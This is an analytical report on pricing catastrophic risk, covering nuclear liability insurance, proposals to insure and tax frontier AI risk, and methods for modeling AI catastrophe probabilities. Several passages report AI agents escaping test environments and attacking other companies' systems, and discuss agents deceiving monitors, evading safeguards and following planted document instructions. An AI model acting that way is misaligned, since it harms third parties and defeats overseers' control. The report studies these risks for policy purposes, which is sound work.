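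Their reasons come from trying to calculate the plausibility step. They estimated that a bomber who reached an American checkpoint would fail 75 percent of the time even without scanners, because guards or passengers might intervene or the bomb might not work. If scanners stop 85 to 90 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, they prevent about 22 successful bombings for every 100 attempts. At that rate, and using TSA's own figures for costs and losses, scanners would break even only if someone attempted a bombing at an American checkpoint every 14 months to five years. TSA's list of plots contains no such attempt in 15 years. Scanners could still be worth buying if they deterred many attackers, but TSA would have needed to argue that they did.

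The agency was short of methods as well as data. In 2010, a National Research Council committee described the department's models of natural hazards as "near state of the art" but found none of its terrorism methods adequate for decisions, according to *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014). Private insurers did price the risk. Mueller and Stewart calculated from premiums that insurers put the yearly chance of an attack on a typical large property below 1 in 30,000. The premiums probably understate the risk somewhat, because the federal government had agreed to cover part of the losses from a major attack.

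### When the loss has no upper limit

Break-even analysis needs a ceiling on the loss. The larger the loss an analyst assumes, the smaller the required reduction, and if the loss is unlimited, any reduction above zero is enough. For the $1 billion safeguard, the requirement changes as follows:

| Assumed loss | Required reduction in yearly probability |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 10 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
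| $100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| $80 quadrillion | 1 in 80 million |

The last row covers the deaths of 8 billion people, valued at $10 million each. This loss is finite, unlike the one in Weitzman's theorem, but it is so large that the test becomes almost useless. No experiment or historical record could show whether a safeguard cuts the yearly probability of human extinction by 1 in 80 million. An official who cannot rule out such a small effect may call it plausible and approve the measure, then approve others for the same reason. Even spending the entire US national income, about $30 trillion a year, would break even at a reduction of roughly 1 in 2,700.

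Opposite policies can both pass a break-even test. Mueller and Stewart quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who observes that worst-case thinking can support building a nuclear plant as easily as banning it. The plant might melt down, but without it a power shortage might bring down society. If both disasters are bad enough, each policy needs only a minute chance of preventing one of them to break even. To choose between the policies, an analyst has to estimate how much each raises the probability of one disaster and lowers that of the other, and the break-even formula doesn't provide those estimates.

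Agencies can make break-even analysis more reliable by calculating the break-even point for several sizes of loss, as Mueller and Stewart did, and by looking for direct evidence that a measure works. Undercover tests provided such evidence for scanners. In 2015 ABC News reported that federal investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. These results are evidence of how much risk the checkpoints remove, though not of how often terrorists will try, and they don't depend on the assumed size of the loss.

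## Insurance and capped liability for reactors and for AI

Officials who can't estimate the probability of a disaster can also leave the estimate to insurers. Insurers lose money if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much, so a premium ought to reflect a careful guess at the risk. Congress brought private insurers into nuclear power in 1957. Several scholars now want lawmakers to do something similar for AI.

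### Why insurers covered only part of a reactor accident

In the 1950s utilities were unwilling to build reactors unless someone insured them against claims from the public. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base their estimates on, but they pooled their capital and offered $60 million of cover per reactor, more than they had ever offered on a single risk. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage, over a hundred times that amount.

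Reactors were hard to insure partly because data was missing, but also because the losses from an accident had no obvious limit and insurers can't credibly promise to pay more than they own. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses a list of conditions for an insurable risk that goes back to the 1980s: losses should happen by chance, the largest possible loss should have a limit, and the premium should be acceptable to both sides.

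Congress created one. The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 capped the total liability for an accident at $560 million. Insurers covered the first $60 million, and the government promised to pay the other $500 million. In return, each utility paid the government a fee based on its plant's power output. That gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully, as Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. (Cristian Trout has written much of the work on insuring AI catastrophes. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a firm in that business.)

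### The layers today

Congress later replaced the government's layer with an industry pool. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current sums for a large reactor:

| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurers |
| Next $15 billion | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor |
| Next $750 million | The same owners, through a 5 percent surcharge |
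| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes to pay |

Utilities pay into the industry pool only after an accident, and they pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year. Victims of a very large accident could therefore wait more than six years for the full amount. In exchange for the cap, reactor owners accept all liability, even if a supplier was at fault, and give up most legal defenses after a severe release. In 2024 Congress extended the system to the end of 2065 for newly licensed reactors. Existing reactors keep their protection for as long as they operate.

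No American reactor accident has gone beyond the first layer of insurance. After Three Mile Island, insurance adjusters gave cash to families who had left their homes. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The liability cap for an American accident like Fukushima, with three damaged reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion, about half of what Fukushima cost the public.

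The private insurance layer has shrunk in real terms, even though insurers have had almost 70 years to learn about reactors. The original $60 million would be nearly $700 million in today's dollars, and the current layer is $500 million.

### Estimates of the subsidy

Because of the cap, utilities don't have to buy insurance against the largest accidents. Economists treat the cost of that insurance as an implicit subsidy, but their estimates differ widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums for the private layer and put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million after Congress enlarged the industry pool in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and cut the later figure to $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000.

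Economists can't calculate the subsidy without an accident probability, which insurers were supposed to supply. Differences in that probability alone can produce most of a spread this wide. Suppose an accident does $100 billion of damage, leaving about $84 billion above the cap. If such accidents happen once in 4,000 reactor-years, the worldwide rate of reactor meltdowns to date, the subsidy is $21 million per reactor per year. If they happen once in 100,000 reactor-years, the limit for large early releases, it is $840,000.

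### Pandemic bonds and rocket launches

Governments have also tried to get investors to price the risk of a catastrophe. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, modeled on the catastrophe bonds already common for hurricanes. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met preset conditions, and the Bank would give that money to poor countries. The safer class mainly covered influenza and paid about 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. The riskier class covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases, and paid about 11 points above it. Donors paid these premiums over the benchmark, which totaled roughly $25 million a year.

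The conditions for payment mattered more than the price. The interest rate was a price for those conditions, which matched the harm poorly. For Ebola, the contract required at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 in a second country. An epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but too few died elsewhere, so the bonds paid nothing. For a coronavirus, 12 weeks had to pass before any payment, and the outbreak had to be large, spreading and still growing. The World Bank confirmed in April 2020 that COVID-19 qualified. By the time the bonds and related contracts released $196 million, the disease had killed well over 100,000 people. The Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

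The US government calculates how much insurance a rocket launch company must buy. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates the "maximum probable loss" for each launch. For losses to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. Analysts work out where debris could fall, how many people it could hit and what the claims would cost. In effect, they read one point off an exceedance curve. The company must insure itself for that amount, up to $500 million. By law, the government pays claims above the insured amount, up to a limit that is now about $4 billion, if Congress appropriates the money.

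This method produces a definite requirement without asking insurers for a probability, but the regulator needs the curve. Even when the physics is good, the dollar values can become outdated. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that the agency was still valuing each casualty at $3 million, a figure from 1988.

### What insurers have done about AI

Most insurance policies don't mention AI, so insurers may be covering AI losses that they never priced. They call this silent coverage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, who include staff of insurers and AI companies, argue that it accounts for most of insurers' exposure to AI losses. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September.

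Many insurers are now trying to get out of this position. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," which includes libel. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses. Several large insurers have filed their own versions, and regulators have approved over 80 percent of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues. By November the exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies too (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*).

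Insurers are not reacting to heavy losses from AI. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion. His colleague Nick Studer added that AI will often be one of several causes of a loss and impossible to separate from the others. Saini (2026) reports both remarks in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which their AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without being told to. Experts are unsure how traditional policy definitions apply to such agents.

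A few insurers sell explicit AI cover, with limits of up to $50 million. They worry most about many claims arriving at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business use, so one defect could harm thousands of policyholders together, much as a hurricane does. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the model's developer, and to put catastrophic risks in a separate pool. That is prudent, but until the pool exists, the exclusion leaves out the losses that policymakers most want insurers to price.

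### Mandatory cover and industry pools

Trout's proposals for that pool closely follow the nuclear example. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that developers of frontier AI should be liable for catastrophes, and for events that could easily have become catastrophes, whether or not they were careless. Only the developers would be liable, and their liability would be capped. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make them any more careful.

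*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) suggests a more detailed version, in which a few leading developers would each have to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use a captive, an insurer that a firm owns and that covers only that firm. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects few would offer much more than $500 million. He therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers don't.

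A mutual insurer formed by AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. To raise $15 billion after an accident, nuclear operators pay $158 million for each of 95 reactors. Five AI companies would have to pay $3 billion each, perhaps just as the accident was destroying confidence in all of them. The largest could afford that, but $15 billion would cover only 1.5 percent of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster, and the victims or the government would bear the rest.

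### The government as insurer of last resort

Trout proposes a mandatory government program for larger losses. For each large training run, developers would pay a fee equal to the expected loss from disasters that no insurer could cover. If a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million.

The probabilities would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. Each expert would give an estimate and predict the others' answers. The government would pay more for answers that proved more common than the group predicted. In theory, an expert who thinks most of the others are honest earns the most by being honest too. Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own estimate when setting its fee.

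The survey rewards people for reporting what they believe, but nobody can check those beliefs against a record of disasters. The fee would also be very sensitive to those beliefs. With human extinction valued at $80 quadrillion, as in the break-even example, even a one-in-a-million chance would mean a fee of $80 billion. Nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction, so the fee would in effect be a tax on risk. Trout accepts this, and would spend some of the revenue on safety research.

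### Punitive damages for near-misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that courts charge for that risk before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller, related harm.

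Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage to a company, and the court finds that releasing the agent carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected uninsurable loss was $100 million, so the court adds that to the damages. If only one in five such releases leads to a successful lawsuit, the court has to add $500 million instead to make developers bear the full expected cost.

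Trout objects that courts would have to estimate these probabilities case by case with little evidence, and that companies might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety. He also doubts that the awards would be constitutional. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are 10 to 50 times the compensation.

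Some catastrophes may have no smaller version, which is a harder problem. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that liability handles uninsurable risks badly if warning shots, or smaller harms from the same risk, are unlikely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepts that developers might learn to prevent the warning shots without reducing the risk of catastrophe. His remedy is to base damages largely on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible in principle, but a jury would need an estimate of this effect, which researchers don't have.

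Weil would combine punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) announcement of his talk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues against scholars who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators act.

### Developers that cannot pay

Liability influences a company only up to the amount it can lose. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay what a court might award. Trout examined whether AI companies could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most insurance any company can buy. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but that many AI startups would go bankrupt. His figures are from 2025, and the leading startups have since become far more valuable, so it is now mainly smaller developers that could not pay $20 billion.

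Almost no AI developer could pay for a disaster that caused $1 trillion in damage. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, whether the damage is $1 trillion or $10 trillion. Insurance can't cover the difference, because the entire American property and casualty industry has only about $1.1 trillion of capital to cover all its risks.

### Whether premiums would reveal the risk

Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a rare catastrophe comes from nuclear reactors. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers were assuming about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, compared with one per 20,000 in WASH-1400. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual events as showing that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

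The longer record, however, suggests that the insurers' figure of 1 in 400 was too high. At that rate, American reactors would have had about 12 meltdowns by now, but they have had one. Compared with the worldwide meltdown rate, the insurers' figure is ten times too high and WASH-1400's is five times too low. Plants became safer after Three Mile Island, so 1 in 400 may have been more accurate in 1981.

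It is also hard to infer a probability from a premium. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, for $500 million of cover. If the premium were all expected loss and every accident used up the full limit, this would imply an accident at that site about every 450 years. But a premium covers more than the expected loss, and insurers add a margin when they are unsure. For AI, insurers mentioned premiums of 6 to 10 percent of cover to Trout, some 30 to 45 times the nuclear rate. Those figures probably reflect the insurers' uncertainty more than any probability they have calculated. Premiums for capped cover also contain no information about losses above the limit.

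Insurers have also failed to anticipate some catastrophes. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks, the price of terrorism cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered business interruptions had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily.

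Trout concludes that insurers price risks well once they have recognized them. He cites their steady profits on nuclear cover, but this is weak evidence because an insurer will profit from covering a rare catastrophe in almost every year, whether or not it charges enough. He argues more convincingly that even a crude premium makes rapid deployment more expensive if it rises with the scale of a developer's operations, which would help if competition is pushing companies to deploy too fast.

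### Inspection instead of price

Insurers may have done more for nuclear safety by inspecting plants than by pricing their risk. Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the private layer of coverage, visit reactor sites, recommend improvements and can add a surcharge to the premium. The engineers' ratings tend to agree with those of the NRC and the industry's own inspectors. The pool has no competitors in this line of insurance, so it can make demands without losing customers.

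The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, also inspects utilities' reactors. The mutual that insures reactor owners against damage to their own plants covers only utilities that belong to the institute. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two top executives lost their jobs. Every utility had a reason to support this enforcement, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them and the owners would share the cost.

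It is hard to tell how much safety the insurers added, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants and tightening its rules over the same period. Nuclear inspectors also knew what a sound valve or a well-trained crew looked like, and had fault trees to show which failures mattered most. AI inspectors would lack these advantages. Cyber insurers, whose field is closer to AI, have struggled to judge how risky individual customers are, but they have made some simple precautions a condition of cover, such as a second proof of identity at login.

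Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to pay specialists to attack a customer's system regularly, and to base premiums partly on the results. Insurers could begin this without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, though they would have to guess how large a discount to give for a good result. Most people with the necessary expertise work for the developers. Trout suggests that a mutual insurer could borrow them, as the nuclear industry's inspectors borrow engineers from utilities. The developers' employees would then be judging the safety of one another's companies.

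## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

Charging developers for the risk of an AI catastrophe requires an estimate of its probability, and there is no accepted estimate. Developers mostly test their models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model passes a set level. Those tests do not measure risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its result. A score may show that an AI model can write ransomware, but the damage also depends on how many criminals use it, how well their targets defend themselves and how much each victim loses.

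Since 2025 several groups of researchers have tried to supply the rest of the calculation, with reactor studies as their main example.

### Adapting reactor risk assessment

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the outline of PRA but replaces its failure rates with broad bands. Nobody can break a neural network down into parts with known failure rates, because its behavior comes from billions of numbers set in training. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs.

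Their assessor therefore starts from a list of characteristics instead of parts, in four categories: what the system can do (such as planning), what it knows about dangerous subjects (such as biochemistry), what its surroundings let it do (such as use the internet freely), and what could be harmed (people, society or the environment). For each characteristic, the assessor supposes that it is as strong as it could plausibly be, holds the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The harm may come from the system's mistakes or from its skill at something nobody wanted it to do.

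The assessor then traces a path from the characteristic to the harm, working forward from the system or backward from the damage. In one example, an AI system answers questions from a collection of documents and can add new ones by itself. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The system adds it to the collection, retrieves it later while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider.

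The assessor estimates the probability of each step in a path, given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies these to get the probability of the whole path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 5 chance that a system can help design a certain weapon, a 1 in 20 chance that someone then uses it to do so, and a 1 in 30 chance that the attack succeeds and kills 100,000 people. The path then has a probability of 1 in 3,000 over the period of the assessment. Test results can inform the estimates for individual steps. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, that is partial evidence of how often an attacker would.

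Wisakanto and colleagues don't expect anyone to know such numbers precisely, so the assessor only has to choose a band. Most of the likelihood bands cover a factor of ten. The severity bands are wider:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
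| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

(At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the damage works out at $10 million per death. The $40 billion at level 4 is a tenth of what that pattern implies and looks like a slip.)

A grid converts the severity and likelihood bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The invented attack has a severity of 4 and a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which gives a risk level of 5. If all three steps were three times more likely, the probability would be about 1 in 110 and the risk level would be 6. If all three were three times less likely, the probability would be 1 in 81,000 and the risk level would be 4. The grid is so coarse that large errors in the probability can have little effect on the risk level. Even if we use the minimum death toll for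 every severity band, a risk level of 8 can mean anything from 4,000 to 5 million expected deaths.

The overall score also differs from a core damage frequency because it is the level of the worst path, not a total, so a system with ten paths at level 5 scores the same as a system with one. When assessors still disagree after discussion, they use the highest well-argued estimate, which raises the score. Overlooking a path can make the score too low. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that two teams might not get the same result. They chose what they call "a mediocre answer to the right question," covering many risks roughly instead of a few precisely.

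### A ransomware model, step by step

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, chose depth over breadth. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a major state. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives the general procedure. Each model multiplies four factors:

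expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, ransomware against small companies. The attackers are a criminal group of about ten people with roughly $1 million to spend. They break in through a flaw in a public web application, copy the victim's files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom averaging about $100,000. The victim has 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

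To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, the modelers divided it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and extracting data. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step works, so they multiplied together the chance of each step working given that the one before it did. Small improvements at each step can therefore greatly raise the overall chance. A seven-step attack succeeds 21 percent of the time if each step works 80 percent of the time, and 48 percent of the time if AI raises each step to 90 percent.

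The team first estimated the losses without AI, mainly from police, government and security-industry data gathered before criminals used AI widely. It then needed to link an AI model's test scores to the four factors. It screened two dozen benchmarks and kept two, each with 40 tasks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark.

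It then invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. They estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task. The risk model has ten factors, counting each step of the attack separately, so five tasks required 50 estimates from each expert. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. Finally, a computer repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

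With invented numbers, the effect of raising every factor by half looks like this:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 75 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $50 million | $253 million |

Disagreements multiply in the same way. Murray and colleagues also asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. Its estimates of the chances of success were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Halving three quantities makes the total an eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

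The human experts also disagreed widely. Their average result was higher than at least three-quarters of the individual results, so a few very high guesses must account for much of the average. One expert's figure was a third of the level without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task, however hard it was.

The other eight models use only simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI. Two of them imply that the AI available in late 2025 reduced the losses from attacks. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but the reduction is also partly due to the team's formula for averages, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the most likely value is 20, a range of 10 to 200 gives an average of about 48, while a range of 15 to 25 gives 20. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data,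 which lowered the average even where the most likely value hardly changed.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates could be too high because the models leave out how defenders would respond and assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards.

A more basic problem with pricing a catastrophe this way is that the method scales up a known amount of crime. For an attack that has never happened, the known number of attempts is zero, and scaling it up still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that modelers would have to get the starting figure some other way. They also think that experts are poor at estimating an average when rare disasters make up much of it, and suggest modeling those disasters separately.

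### Networks of linked probabilities

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate the probability that the risk from a type of threat has crossed a stated limit. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to the others whose probability depends on it. SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, but each follows one attack from start to finish. Jackson and colleagues want a network to represent the whole type of threat, including the defenses against it.

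The case study is phishing, and an invented example shows how the method works. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a new AI model can write emails good enough to fool trained staff. A phishing campaign succeeds 30 percent of the time if the model can and 5 percent if it can't, so the overall chance of success is 17.5 percent. Testers then give the model a task that a capable model completes 80 percent of the time and an incapable one 20 percent, and the model completes it. The probability that the model is capable rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the chance that a campaign succeeds rises to 25 percent. An analyst could also include better email filters in the calculation and see how much they lower that chance.

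The main drawback of a Bayesian network is the number of estimates it needs. A fact that depends on three yes-or-no questions needs 8 probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and a fact that depends on ten needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a basic network can't show attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

### What blocks the transfer from reactors

Researchers from all three projects later wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts about the state of the field. The report describes obstacles that affect every method so far. The researchers want risk modeling to succeed, which makes their criticisms more credible.

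Nobody can list all the ways an AI system might cause harm. Reactor engineers could work backward from melted fuel to its possible causes, but people can use a general-purpose AI system for almost anything. Modelers have to pick a few scenarios, so workshop participants thought that many current methods give only a lower limit on the risk. A lower limit can help to compare safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe.

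AI systems also change faster than anyone can model them. Jackson and colleagues begin their phishing paper with two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. Early that year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organizations in a month, but still directed much of the work. By November, a Chinese state-sponsored group was using AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of its tactical operations. An estimate based on the first case would have been out of date within the year. SaferAI's figures for "current" AI describe October 2025, and developers have released several generations of stronger models since.

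Human adversaries are another difficulty. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its reactor study, but most of the AI scenarios so far consist of sabotage, theft or fraud. An attack can last for weeks while both sides change tactics. In scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the system itself may be the adversary and try to evade its safeguards.

Common-cause failures, which caused trouble in reactor studies, also complicate estimates of AI risk. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the steps of an attack tend to succeed together. The number of pairs that might be linked rises from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues say most current models ignore these links. SaferAI's approach captures some of them, because its experts estimate each step given the previous step and the same test score.

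The data are poor as well. Benchmarks can show that a capability exists, but not how often anyone would use it. Incident databases often record that an attack happened, but not which tools the attackers used or whether AI made a difference. Even the level of crime without AI is getting harder to measure, as criminals adopt AI in ways investigators can't see. Few people know enough about both AI and the relevant kind of attack to fill these gaps with good judgments. Experts simulated by AI models cost less, but using them means relying on AI to estimate the danger from AI.

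Finally, there is no agreed way to tell whether a risk model is right. Actuaries can check a flood model against actual floods, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way, and waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the model's purpose. The workshop did not settle on a standard, but participants suggested partial checks. Modelers can vary each input to see whether their conclusions hold. They can also test single steps with an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well novices with an AI model and novices without one do the same task. Such a study could disprove one of the estimates but could not confirm the total.

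### The reply from reactor history

Defenders of risk modeling point out that reactor studies also started with very little data, yet Rasmussen's estimate came within a factor of about five of the later worldwide record. Murray and colleagues add that nuclear analysts also had to rely on expert judgment and the industry took decades to refine its methods.

Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves and understood how a core melts. AI modelers have no close equivalent of either, which makes the comparison with reactors less encouraging. Reactors also changed slowly enough for the methods of estimating risk to keep up with them.

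The reply is more convincing about what risk models are for. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that two models with very different estimates of total risk may still rank the same safeguard as most helpful. This fits Rasmussen's experience, since his ranking of accident causes held up better than his estimate of total risk.

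For this reason they recommend using several models at once, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters can give more weight to the models that predicted past weather best, and there are no past AI catastrophes to base such weights on. Averaging the models also doesn't account for a scenario that all of them leave out.

Touzet and colleagues looked at five other industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against the events they consider unacceptable. AI developers can't yet offer strong guarantees of this kind because they don't understand well enough how their models reach decisions.

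### Surveys of experts

Some researchers ask experts for the total probability of an AI catastrophe instead of estimating it scenario by scenario. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group of respondents estimated the chance of this happening because people can't control AI, and their median was 10 percent. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so these answers depend partly on the wording or on who happened to get which question.

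The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which specialists debated with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Spread evenly over the years, these estimates equal annual probabilities of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

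An analyst could use these figures as a starting point, or to check whether a model's total is far from what informed people believe, but not for much more. Nobody has a track record of predicting such events, and a single overall percentage doesn't show how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk. SaferAI's narrower questions are more useful for that, because an uplift study can show that some of the answers are wrong.

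### Incidents as precursors

In cases disclosed in 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. These cases may be equivalent to the near-accidents that nuclear regulators study as precursors, because at least one barrier failed each time but the damage was far short of a catastrophe.

To turn such cases into a rate, analysts need to know how many opportunities there were. Suppose developers recorded 10 escapes in 10 million agent runs, or one per million. If each escape had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the remaining safeguards and causing a disaster, escapes would cause one disaster per billion runs on average. At 100 million runs a year, that is one every ten years.

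The 1 in 1,000 figure would be much harder to establish than the number of escapes. Nuclear analysts calculate the equivalent figure from fault trees and records of equipment failures. For AI, analysts would need to know how often each remaining barrier stops an agent that is trying to get past it. The barriers might also fail together, for example if they all depend on a monitor that the agent has learned to deceive. Escapes during hacking tests may also be a poor guide to ordinary use, since testers give agents hacking tasks.

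State laws will produce some of the records. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours. But California defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model or having it stolen counts only if someone is killed or injured as a result. Deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside tests designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers might therefore not have to report an escape that hurt nobody, although a precursor program mostly studies harmless failures.

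To calculate a rate, someone would have to collect at least the following:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Number of agent runs, by model and level of access | Measuring exposure, as reactor-years do |
| Every breach of a barrier, including harmless ones | Counting precursors |
| Which barriers failed, which held, and why | Estimating the chance that the rest would fail, and finding shared causes |
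| Whether it was a test, and what the agent's instructions were | Separating tests from ordinary use |
| Who or what detected the breach | Estimating how many breaches nobody noticed |

Analysts could estimate how many breaches went unnoticed the way astronomers use repeat sightings to estimate how many asteroids they have missed. If one monitor catches 60 breaches and a second, independent monitor catches 50, including 30 that the first also caught, the true total is probably about 100. The total would be higher if some agents had learned to hide from both monitors. Analysts would also have to decide how far a rate measured on one model applies to its successor, which may be more capable and behave differently.

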